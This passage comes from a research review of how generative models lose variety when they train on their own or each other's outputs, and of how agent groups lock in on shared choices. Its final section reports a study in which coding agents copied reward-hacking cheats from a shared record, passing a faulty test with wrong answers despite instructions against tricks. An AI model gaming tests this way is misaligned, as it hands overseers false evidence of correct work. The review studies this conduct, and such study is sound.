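Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was an image classifier's estimate of the probability that the picture showed an airplane, airplanes dominated the generated images within ten rounds. Another test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whatever class it had assigned. Although this reward wasn't tied to any particular class, some classes grew at the expense of others, presumably because they were easier for the classifier to recognize. The second result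 seems more relevant to real filters, since a developer could easily choose such a reward without intending to favor any subject.

### Checking for correct answers

The case for filtering is strongest where answers are right or wrong. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a task with two possible labels, where a share p of the generated labels is wrong. A verifier, which may be a person or a program, keeps a fraction φ of the correctly labeled examples and a fraction ψ of the wrongly labeled ones. Correct labels are in the majority among the examples it keeps if

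(1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

They proved that a model trained on the kept examples gets everything right if p is below this threshold and everything wrong if p is above it.

For example, a verifier that keeps 90 percent of correct labels and 30 percent of wrong ones has a threshold of 0.75. If 700 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it keeps 270 correct labels and 210 wrong ones, so the correct labels are now the majority. The sudden switch from perfect to useless depends on unlimited data. The proof also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently. It covers only certain kinds of data, simple linear models and one round of training, so it doesn't describe a long loop.

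The team then trained a neural network to compute eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. When the network generated 50 answers to each problem, at least one was within 1 percent of the correct answer 60 percent of the time. Its most probable answer was that accurate only 19 percent of the time. Picking the most probable answer, much like following the strongest trail, usually missed the good answers the network had generated.

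A new network trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the one that had generated them. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new network did as well as the generator when the verifier kept every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, a fraction calculated from the reported threshold. The theorem would suggest that a generator wrong about 80 percent of the time needs a stricter verifier. One possible reason for the difference is that an eigenvalue problem has many wrong answers, which don't all train the new network toward the same error.

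News summaries were harder to check. Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 write summaries, then kept the one-eighth of them that shared the most words with summaries by professionals. A model trained on these beat one trained on the full set of human summaries. But when Llama 3 chose which of Llama 2's summaries to keep, the result was about as good as random selection, although Llama 3 is the better summarizer, so a model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at judging another model's attempts.

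None of these scores measured variety. That hardly matters for eigenvalues, but an article can have many good summaries. A filter that favors overlap with one of them could discard other good ones even as the score rises.

Over many rounds of retraining, a model can take on its verifier's mistakes. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied linear regression, in which a model estimates how strongly each input affects a number. Their verifier has its own estimate and rejects data points that lie too far from it. Early on, this removes noise and brings the model closer to the truth. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, including any error in it. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it converges to.

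A test with handwritten digits shows how large the early gains can be. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 real digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs. With a filter, the model eventually produced digits that looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without one, the digits degraded badly and lost their variety.

These results suggest that filtering improves quality but reduces variety whenever the filter correctly ranks some outputs above others. The lost variety doesn't matter if the removed outputs were errors, but it does harm if they were good answers that the filter ranked lower, or if a better answer conflicts with what the verifier treats as correct.

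### Where the correspondence may fail

Pheromone on one road has no direct effect on pheromone on another, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many different outputs. This weakens the prediction of permanent loss, because a network can construct outputs that were missing from its training data, while a frequency table can't produce a word whose count has reached zero. The slower collapse of sequence-generating networks is consistent with this difference.

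Shared parameters may also spread a narrow habit to questions that never appeared in the generated data. In the road-repair example, the middle stretches gained pheromone because they were part of more solutions. A stock phrase that suits many answers might become more probable in a similar way. Both possibilities are analogies, and no theorem here establishes how strong either effect is.

Systematic training errors can matter more than drift. Suppose an answer has a 50 percent share, and a million outputs determine its new share each round. Chance typically moves the share by 0.05 percentage points a round, but only by about 0.5 points over 100 rounds, because many of the moves cancel. A constant bias of 0.1 points a round would move it by 10 points over the same 100 rounds, and more data wouldn't reduce the bias. A bias toward common outputs, such as the one a low sampling temperature creates,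 strengthens the prediction of lock-in, while a bias that spreads probability more evenly weakens it. The drift formulas alone aren't enough to determine which kind of bias a given model has.

Disagreement about what is good does not necessarily protect variety. Suppose two designs, A and B, start with equal shares. Sixty percent of users prefer A, the rest prefer B, and everyone picks their preferred design three times out of four. A then wins 55 percent of comparisons, the same as if a single user had a weak preference for it. A's calculated share reaches 95 percent after about 29 rounds, although 40 percent of users still prefer B. Disagreement slows the loss of variety, but only an exact balance of preferences prevents it. A model that learned which users want which design could serve both groups, but this simple loop cannot distinguish between users.

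*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a loop in which exposure to outputs gradually changes what users like. If training relies only on outputs that users picked, the system moves toward one of several end states, each dominated by a single output, and an early advantage decides which one. This closely resembles the two-bridge experiment and strengthens the prediction of lock-in. Ferbach and colleagues' result, in which the best output wins however rare it was, depends on tastes staying fixed.

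New human data weaken the prediction more than any of the other differences. In the frequency-table model with 100 samples per round and a choice between two equally good words, expected variety no longer falls to zero if an average of one sample per round is fresh human text. By calculation, it settles at about 66 percent of its level in human writing, and at 95 percent with ten human samples. One human sample per round still preserves about two-thirds in a larger body of text, so protection against drift depends on the number of human examples, not their share. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* compares fresh data to migration, which brings lost variants back into a population.

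When retraining favors the outputs users prefer, the share of human data limits how rare an unpopular output can become. In the model of Ferbach and colleagues, each round can mix human data with picked outputs. If half of the mixture is human data, every output in that data keeps at least half of its original frequency, whatever users prefer, but if only 1 percent is human, an unpopular output can lose up to 99 percent of its frequency. In their CIFAR-10 test with the confidence reward, where two-thirds of the data was real, the ten classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

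Wei and colleagues similarly proved that with enough outside data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data failed to protect the model from users who deliberately pick outputs that others dislike.

All of these results assume that the human data is independent of the models. This is no longer a very good assumption for new web pages, since many contain the outputs of other models.

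## What happens when several models train on a shared pool of outputs?

Models that train on a shared pool become more alike, but each can also learn things its own data lacked. Experiments with small models have found both effects, sometimes in the same run. How different the models remain depends largely on how much of its own real data each one keeps using. Convergence does not necessarily improve their answers, because models can converge on a right answer, a wrong one, or one of many equally good ones.

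### How much difference survives

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, represent a group of models as an interaction graph, a diagram of which model learns from which, with a weight on each link. (Wei also led the study of changing tastes in the previous section.) In each retraining round, a model trains on

its own real data + λ × a weighted average of the outputs of the models it learns from

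The weights add up to 1 for each model, and a model can be one of its own sources. λ is the weight of synthetic (machine-generated) data relative to real data, so λ = 1 means half of each and λ = 4 means four-fifths synthetic. Each model's real data stay the same from round to round but can differ from the other models' real data.

To measure between-model diversity, Wei and colleagues convert every output into a list of numbers, average these over each model's outputs, and take the variance of the averages across models. Once the system has settled, they compare this variance with the same measure for the models' real data.

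In the simplest case, every model learns equally from the outputs of all the models in a shared pool. With λ = 1, half of a model's training data come from its own source and half from the pool. If each model reproduces its training mixture accurately, the pool's average equals the average of the real data from all the sources. Each model therefore ends up halfway between its own data and that common average. Halving every model's distance from the average divides the variance by four, so a quarter of the original diversity remains. For other values of λ, the remaining fraction is 1/(1 + λ)².

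| Synthetic share of training data | λ | Between-model diversity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 81% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 56% |
| 50% | 1 | 25% |
| 80% | 4 | 4% |

The second row is close to the estimated share of web pages with AI text, but it isn't a forecast, because developers filter what they scrape.

For other graphs, Wei and colleagues proved that the remaining diversity is at most

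1/(1 + λκ)²

of the diversity in the real data. The number κ measures how well connected the graph is. (Mathematically, it is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the identity matrix minus the matrix of link weights.) It is 1 for the uniform pool and 0 if the models form groups with no links between them. For a ring of ten models in which each learns equally from its two neighbors, κ is 1 − cos 36°, or about 0.19. With λ = 1, the bound is then about 70 percent.

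By calculation, a ring keeps at most that 70 percent, and only if the real data change gradually around the ring, so that neighbors resemble each other. If the models differ at random, it keeps about 32 percent on average. If two kinds of data alternate around the ring, it keeps only 11 percent, less than the uniform pool. Few links protect diversity well only if they join models that were already similar.

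The bound also requires symmetric links, the same λ for every model and no error in reproducing the training mixture. Symmetry is the least realistic of these conditions, since a leading model may learn nothing from the models distilled from it. For one-way links, Wei and colleagues proved only a looser bound, which is never below twice the diversity of the real data and so doesn't guarantee any loss of diversity.

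One-way links can even raise diversity. Suppose one of ten models has unusual data and the other nine have identical data. If four of the nine learn from the unusual model with λ = 1 and everyone else trains alone, the variance across models rises by about a fifth. If all nine learn from it, the variance falls to a quarter of its original value, as it does in the uniform pool. But the nine move halfway toward the unusual model's data, whereas a uniform pool draws all ten toward their common average.

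### Less difference is not always less variety

In the idealized uniform pool, the models grow more alike, but the group as a whole loses no variety. Suppose the first of the two models that suggest café names has real data containing only A and B, and the second only C and D. With λ = 1, the first ends up suggesting A and B 37.5 percent of the time each, and C and D 12.5 percent each. The second does the reverse. Customers as a group still hear all four names equally often.

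The connectedness bound alone gives no reason to expect premature convergence. Something else, such as drift, amplification or systematic training error, has to remove options from the pool.

A shared pool can slow drift. If ten frequency-table models each add a million words per round and all train on the whole pool, word frequencies drift as slowly as in one model that generates ten million words per round. However, all ten tables are identical after the first round, so they share every mistake. Splitting a fixed number of words among more models does almost nothing to slow drift, because drift depends on the total number of words in the pool. If many models do better than one with the same total amount of text, there must be another reason.

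### Disturbances that grow or die out

The calculations above assume that the system settles. To find out when it does, Wei and colleagues considered a small shift in one model's outputs. Models that learn from it shift too, and each may pass on a larger or smaller shift than it received. They gave every model an amplification factor, an upper limit on how much its retraining can magnify what comes in:

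β = λM / (α + λ(α − Lε))

Here M is how strongly changes in other models' outputs affect this model's training, and α is how firmly its real data hold it in place (unrelated to the exponent in Ant System). The term Lε reduces that hold when the synthetic data differ from the model's real data. Multiplying each link's weight by the β of the model that receives the data gives a matrix. Small disturbances die out if the matrix's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor per round, is below 1.

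The theorem guarantees stability only if the product of the factors around every loop in the graph is below 1. Suppose two models learn only from each other, and their factors are 1.5 and 0.5. A shift grows by up to half at the first model and shrinks by at least half at the second, so after a full loop it is at most 75 percent of its original size and the system is stable. If the first model learned only from itself, its factor of 1.5 would not meet the condition.

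The researchers checked the theorem on four simple equations standing in for models, one of which overreacted to its input by a factor of 1.8. When half the data was synthetic, disturbances shrank by 10 percent a round if the models were not linked, and by 40 percent if all four learned equally from one another. The overreacting model was unstable on its own once synthetic data exceeded 56 percent of the mixture, but the connected system stayed stable up to 83 percent. The averaging that makes models more alike can therefore also stabilize a model that would be unstable on its own.

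An unstable model can also harm the models connected to it. In another test, four small neural networks learned to generate points around eight centers on a circle. One, a generative adversarial network, was less stable than the others. All four did worse when it took part directly in the strongest feedback loops, and the effect was weaker when it did not.

The theorem covers only small disturbances near a steady state and assumes that such a state exists. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails the test may still be stable. The quantities in β would be hard to measure for a large language model, so the result is more useful for understanding feedback than for certifying that a real group of models is stable.

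### Image generators that share pictures

Wei and colleagues also trained four image generators on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Two were diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, and two used a related method called flow matching. In each round, every generator made 10,000 images and then trained on a mixture of 10,000 real and generated ones.

In the first experiment, all four generators had real photographs from every class. As the synthetic share rose, the generated images resembled real ones less, regardless of how the models were connected. In the second, one generator had all ten classes, and the other three had only some of them: cats and deer; dogs and frogs; or horses, ships and trucks. The generators became more alike with more synthetic data or denser links, and putting more weight on the same links made this happen faster.

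These trends agree with the theory, but the experiment does not test the bound's actual values. The CIFAR-10 results also appear to come from single runs, whereas the results for points on a circle are averages over three runs.

When the generators trained mostly on their own outputs, the measured difference between them did not fall as the synthetic share rose. Wei and colleagues attribute this to instability, in which each model deteriorated in its own way and so stayed far from the others. In the experiments with points on a circle, a large synthetic share could even raise measured diversity, though results varied widely between runs. This is like the café case in which each model narrows to a different favorite, but here the favorites are bad. A high between-model score is therefore a good sign only if the models' outputs are still good and each model still produces a range of them.

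### Learning from data that nobody shared

Exchanging outputs has a benefit that a measure of difference can't capture. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, the published version of their work on training data, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) analyzed developers who each have private data, share some public data and train on a pool of everyone's outputs. Their mathematical model uses linear regression, which predicts a number from several inputs.

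Suppose one developer has prices only for houses with gardens, so it can't work out how much a garden adds to the price. A second developer has prices for houses with and without gardens. Once the second model's predictions enter the pool, the first model can learn the value of a garden, although its developer never obtains the second developer's data. In the theory, each model's estimate is, on average, a weighted combination of the estimates that the public data and each private dataset would give. The weights on other developers' private data start at zero and can become positive after the first exchange. Vu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the systematic error from gaps in a model's own data vanishes over many rounds.

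Training on a shared pool of outputs works well only if the models also keep using some original data. If they train only on generated data, random error grows with each round. In a simulated system of four models, overall accuracy was highest when half the training data was generated and half was original, with the original half split equally between private and public sources.

The theory assumes that one true relationship underlies all the data, so models that converge on it are improving. This assumption suits predicting house prices better than naming a café, where many different answers can be good.

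Vu and colleagues started an experiment with three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Meta. They gave each copy a different private task (science questions, school mathematics or reasoning questions) and the same collection of books as public data. The models then went through 15 rounds. The table gives averages calculated from the reported losses. A lower loss means the model gave the correct answers a higher probability.

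| | Loss on own task | Loss on the other models' tasks | Gap between best and worst model on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.63 | 3.67 | 1.40 |
| After 15 rounds, no generated data | 2.63 | 3.85 | 1.63 |
| After 15 rounds, half generated | 2.63 | 2.80 | 0.20 |
| After 15 rounds, all generated | 2.97 | 2.95 | 0.07 |

When half the training data was generated, the models kept their own skills and became much better at tasks for which they had no original data. For example, the science model's loss on mathematics fell from 3.1 to 1.9, which means the typical probability it gave each correct word or word piece rose from about 4.5 percent to about 15 percent. When all the data was generated, the three models became almost interchangeable and each lost some skill at its own task.

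The gap in the last column shows that the models' performance converged, but two models can score equally well with different answers. Vu and colleagues therefore compared the answers of two Llama models. They converted each completion into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated the similarity, where 1 is the closest possible match. With half the data generated, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics. Similarity fell on both when the models did not exchange outputs.

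On the public books, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with exchange, but it also rose to 0.59 without exchange. Most of the increase could therefore have come from training on the same books. Real models' training data also overlap heavily, so a rise in similarity isn't enough to tell whether two models are learning from each other or from the same human text.

Experiments with Llama models of up to three billion parameters gave a similar pattern of losses. But the set-up favored transfer between tasks. Each model generated text by completing prompts from its own task, so the pool covered the subjects on which the researchers tested the other models. The experiments also didn't measure how many different good answers a single model could give.

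### One model or sixteen?

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models degrade less than one, given the same total amount of text and computing. They started with 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and divided a set of Wikipedia articles equally among them. After training on its own part, each copy wrote continuations of passages from the articles. The researchers pooled and shuffled all the continuations, divided them equally among the models and trained the models again, for ten rounds in all.

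They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The texts were Wikipedia passages that the models hadn't trained on. To compare groups, they averaged each group's perplexity over all its models and all the rounds so far.

| Model | One model is best for | Best number over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | first three rounds | 4 |
| GPT-2 | first two rounds | 4 |
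| OPT-350m and GPT-2 Medium (larger versions) | not compared here | 16 |

A single model started with the advantage of all the data but deteriorated quickly. The sixteen models, with about 470 passages each, started badly and improved. Because the score averages all rounds, a poor start lowers a group's score even if it does well later. When Hodel and West extended the OPT-125m experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

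A lone model collapsed faster when it was larger, while groups of four or more OPT models held up better. This is weak evidence that scale alone doesn't solve the problem, because even the larger models had only about 350 million parameters.

Dividing the data changes more than the number of models. Each of the sixteen also gets a sixteenth of the text and of the training steps per round, so it might deteriorate less simply because it changes less. Hodel and West ran several further tests to separate these explanations:

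- Changing the amount of data for a single model made little difference to how it deteriorated.
- Two identical models that each trained on the full amount of data didn't prevent collapse.
- Two models that started with different parts of the articles did better than two that started with the same part.
- An OPT model paired with a GPT-2 model did better than one paired with another OPT model, although all had the same original data.

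The last test is the most convincing because the amount of text and its original content stayed the same. Together, the tests suggest that differences between the models help, and that the number of models matters less in itself. The comparisons were only between one model and two, or between one pair and another, so they don't show how much of the advantage of sixteen models comes from differences between them and how much from smaller portions of data.

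The researchers' explanation is that the same text can be useful to one model and useless to another, because a model's output may contain little that is new to that model but something new to its neighbor, as in the garden example. As evidence, they found that a fresh OPT-125m did about equally well whether it was trained on the single model's outputs or on those of the sixteen, so the pooled text wasn't simply better.

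### Real data, temperature and the limits of perplexity

In one variation, Hodel and West replaced 10 percent of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in every round. This improved accuracy most for the single model, which received far more human passages than any of the sixteen models did, so the gap between one model and many shrank. The best number of models still rose with the number of rounds, much as before.

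Changing the sampling temperature had a similarly small effect on the best number of models. In the main experiment, the models always searched for a highly probable continuation, with no random sampling, so the drift formulas don't describe this loop. Training errors and the amplification of common phrases are likelier causes of the decline. A temperature of 1, which should remove much of the amplification, slightly reduced the single model's perplexity over the ten rounds and made little difference to that of the sixteen models. The program still chose each next word from only the 50 most probable options, so rare words remained at a disadvantage. A temperature of 2 sharply worsened perplexity in the early rounds, and the sixteen models did not recover.

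Perplexity measures accuracy rather than variety, so a model can predict Wikipedia well on average and still give the same answer every time someone asks for a café name. The study's closest measure of variety is the spread of perplexity across passages. This spread was wider in groups with more models, but it narrowed between the first and last rounds in every group, including the sixteen whose accuracy improved. Having more models seems to have either slowed the narrowing or started it from a wider spread.

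### When two models supply each other's data

Two connected models don't always correct each other. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) analyzes a text model that chooses captions from a fixed list and an image model that makes a picture for each one. To retrain the text model, the procedure takes N pictures, estimates how likely each caption was to have produced each picture, and averages the results.

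If pictures for different captions look very similar, a picture of a dog might count partly toward "dog" and partly toward "wolf". The caption frequencies then barely change, and the loss of variety can be arbitrarily slow. If every picture clearly belongs to one caption, it counts only toward that caption, and retraining amounts to drawing N captions at random and counting them, which is ordinary drift. Expected caption variety then falls by a fraction 1/N per update, the fastest rate possible in this system.

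Retraining the image model moves the system from the first case toward the second. The pictures for each caption become more uniform, which makes the captions easier to tell apart and speeds up their loss. In turn, pictures for rare captions lose variety faster because the image model has fewer of them to learn from. By Gao and Li's approximation, a caption one-tenth as common loses variety in its pictures about ten times as fast.

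This two-model setup differs from the uniform pool because neither model has an independent source of information about the other's task. Each trains on material that the other's narrowing has already affected. Wei and colleagues report that Hu, Rostami and Thomason also found that the performance of two coupled models could improve briefly and still decline over time.

Outside material prevents total collapse in Gao and Li's system. Suppose N is 100 and a new caption enters every tenth round on average, with 5 percent of the text model's probability. By their formula, the long-run average chance that two randomly chosen captions differ is then at least 9 percent. Adding a fixed number of human pictures for every caption in each round also preserves some variety in the image model. Both guarantees are for a simple system in which the text model is only a table of probabilities and the image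 model is only a set of bell curves.

### How the results fit together

The three main studies measured different things under different conditions, so their results seem to conflict. Exchanging outputs removed diversity in one, improved skills in another, and worked better with more diversity in the third.

| Study | Real data in later rounds | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Each model keeps its own, in varying amounts | Difference between models | Falls with more synthetic data and denser links |
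| Vu and colleagues | Private and public data, in varying amounts | Accuracy on each model's task | Models learn each other's tasks and perform more alike |
| Hodel and West | None, or 10 percent | Accuracy on Wikipedia text | More models do better over more rounds |

One explanation consistent with the results is that models benefit from exchanging outputs as long as they differ in something worth learning, but the exchange reduces those differences. Private real data can renew the differences in every round. In the experiment by Vu and colleagues, models that kept using original data retained their own skills while learning new ones. Models that stopped using it became interchangeable and somewhat worse at their own tasks.

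Hodel and West's main experiment uses no private real data after the first round. In the theory of Wei and colleagues, this corresponds to an unlimited λ, and all differences within a connected group would eventually disappear. But the theory assumes that every model fits its new data completely in each round, while the models in the experiment trained briefly and kept much of what they had learned. Their differences could therefore last for many rounds. The advantage of larger groups was still growing after 20 rounds, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have ended later.

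Only some of this counts as premature convergence. The models that learned each other's tasks became more alike and more accurate, so their convergence was mostly an improvement. Hodel and West's single model is closer to premature convergence, since it narrowed and became worse at predicting real text while more varied groups did better. None of the three studies tested the case that matters most for open-ended questions, where models agree on one acceptable answer and stop producing other good ones.

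### From small models to large systems

Small experiments can show that an effect is possible and what makes it stronger or weaker, but not how fast it happens among leading models or whether the best number of models is four, sixteen or something else. In the second CIFAR-10 experiment, three of the four generators had no classes of photographs in common, whereas developers of large language models use much of the same web data. Real systems may therefore gain less from exchanging outputs than these experiments suggest, and may also have less diversity to lose.

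Vu and colleagues' review of training data lists four generations each of Llama and GPT, so by that count each family has been through only about as many rounds as Hodel and West's single model needed to lose its lead. Hodel and West's rounds were much harsher, though, because generated text replaced all or nearly all of the original text. With a smaller synthetic share, the same change would presumably take more generations.

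All three studies also left out the filters and rewards that developers use to select data. If every developer selects for the same qualities, models could converge faster than they would without selection. Selecting for different users or tasks could instead keep models different, even while they learn from one another.

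## Can agents lock in by copying each other without retraining?

Agents can lock in without any change to their models if they share a record, such as a file or a list of past answers, that each agent reads before acting and adds to afterwards. Similarly, in the two-bridge experiment, only the ants' trail changed. In recent experiments, groups of language-model agents have settled on shared names and copied forbidden shortcuts in this way. This was not always harmful, since some groups had no better option.

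### Two unlucky tests

A group can lock in on an error even if every agent reasons perfectly. The economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published this argument in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own private information.

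Suppose agents choose one after another between two repairs for a program, A and B, and only A works. Each agent runs its own test, which points to the working repair 70 percent of the time. It can see which repairs earlier agents chose, but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

| Agent | Its own test points to | What earlier choices reveal | Its choice |
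|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | nothing | B |
| 2 | B | one test for B | B |
| 3 | A | two tests for B | B |
| 4 | A | two tests for B | B |
| 5 | A | two tests for B | B |

Agent 3 can work out that the first two tests pointed to B. Even if its own test points to A, the tests favor B two to one, so B has a 70 percent chance of being right and agent 3 should choose it. Agent 4 knows that agent 3 would have chosen B whatever its test showed, so agent 3's choice adds no evidence. Agent 4 and every agent after it are therefore in the same position as agent 3. Even if a thousand more agents run tests and 700 of the tests point to A, every agent will choose B.

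With these rules, a cascade starts once the revealed tests favor one repair by two. By calculation, 58 percent of groups are in a cascade after two agents and 99 percent after ten. About 16 percent of cascades settle on the wrong repair, and adding agents doesn't lower that figure. If 101 agents voted using only their own tests, the majority would be wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 groups.

The cascade persists because agents share their choices but not their evidence. If agent 20 posted its test result along with its choice, and the result pointed to A, the lead for B would shrink from two tests to one. Agent 21 would then follow its own test again, and its choice would give later agents new information.

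*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, language-model agents that update their beliefs in this way also settle on the same choice in finite time. Real agents may reason less carefully, or give other agents' choices too much or too little weight, so the argument shows only that careful reasoning isn't enough to prevent lock-in.

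### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents would settle on a shared name without being asked to. They usually ran 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five interactions but wasn't told it was part of a wider group.

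With each of the four models the researchers tested, all the agents eventually used the same letter, and with three of the models this happened by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The letters were equally useful, so a group lost nothing by choosing one over another.

However, some letters won more often than others. In a simpler version with only Q and M, agents with no memory chose each letter about equally often, yet most groups settled on M. The researchers also tested how many agents had to keep playing the other letter to overturn an established one.

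| Model | M as first choice | Groups that settled on M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The preference for M arose from how agents responded to their histories. For example, a Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match twice, playing Q and then M, chose M next 55 percent of the time. When it had failed to match after playing M and then Q, it chose M 85 percent of the time, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 55 percent of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56 percent of the time overall, and successful matches then increased M's lead. A test of a single agent's first choice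 would have missed this bias. The evidence is weaker for Claude, since an unbiased process would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time.

The last two columns show that agreement can range from very fragile to very hard to change. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without outside pressure, so Q was not locked in. Llama 2 groups kept M until two-thirds of the agents were committed to Q. These thresholds come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3, and depend on the choice of letters and the length of the agents' memory.

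A larger group doesn't necessarily behave more neutrally. A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), found that interaction could strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or override the original. Above a critical group size, the outcome was predictable and depended much less on chance. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared opinion formation in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As group size increased, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. As in an ant colony, adding members reduces the effect of chance more than it reduces amplification.

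### Reading each other's answers

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, simulated models reading each other's answers on the internet, without the naming game's reward for agreeing. They started a shared store with 20 human-written posts about cryptocurrency: seven positive, seven neutral and six negative. In each of 60 rounds, three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral read a random half of the store and gave one-sentence answers about Bitcoin's prospects. Each model wrote 40 answers per round, one of which was added to the store. By the end, the models had written nine in ten of the posts.

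A combined measure of the distance between the models' average answers fell from over 20 to about 5. Each model's own answers also became much more alike. At first, the Llama model predicted a stable price of around $30,000 while the market waited for news on interest rates. By the end, all three models predicted wider adoption and closed with a warning about "market volatility and security concerns".

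Wang and colleagues also proved that the differences vanish in a simplified version of the system that uses mixtures of bell curves. But the experiment with language models covered only one question and had no comparison group in which people kept writing the new posts. The models also read more posts as the store grew, from 10 at the start to about 100 at the end. Two random halves of a large store resemble each other more than two random halves of a small one, so the answers would probably have become somewhat more alike even if people had written every post.

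Although there was no known right answer, the models lost a range of reasonable views, which could matter to someone who asked several models to hear different opinions.

### Songs that are popular because they are popular

To find out whether a group missed something better, researchers need to know what its members would have chosen alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of agents worked independently. Sixteen other groups also saw how many times agents in their own group had already recommended each song, and eight of these groups saw the most recommended songs listed first.

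Recommendations moved away from independent judgment in every model, and different songs did well in different groups. When popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did in every model. Songs that independent agents liked still tended to do better in all the populations.

Hashemi and colleagues compared these results with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download. In 15 of its 16 groups with visible download counts, later choices were closer to the independent ranking than earlier ones. The language models did not consistently correct themselves this way. More capable models generally followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 departed from its independent choices about as little as people did when popular songs were listed first. The comparison with people is only rough, because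 people in Music Lab heard the songs and could sample as many as they liked, while the agents read the lyrics of exactly four.

Because an agent's weights are fixed, so is its response to a given record, like h and k in the formula for the two bridges. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) used this to predict how far a post would spread through a network of agents. Measurements of a single agent were enough, as long as they captured how its response depended on how many of its contacts had shared the post.

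### Cheating that spreads

The clearest case of agents copying a worse option comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to use tricks to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. A cheating agent might write code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

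The study consisted of 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file, which showed each member's last submission and labeled it accepted if it had passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent cheated. In another experiment, Vaid traced this increase to one sentence in the team instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once an accepted cheat was in the file, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

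Vaid also planted records and changed one detail at a time, which is stronger evidence that the record caused the cheating. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

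The acceptance label works somewhat like a pheromone deposit, since it rewards whatever passes the check. But agents also copied rejected cheats, perhaps because the record gave them a working method. Every correct program had failed the faulty test, while the cheat had passed it. Claude Opus 5.5 responded differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

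To test larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. In networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

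Warnings helped most when they came early. In teams that saw one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent did when the record already listed the cheat as accepted. Like the posted test result in the repair example, a warning gives other agents evidence as well as a choice. But these agents had known the rule from the start, so they were not simply mistaken about what the instructions allowed.

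### Does debate correct the group?

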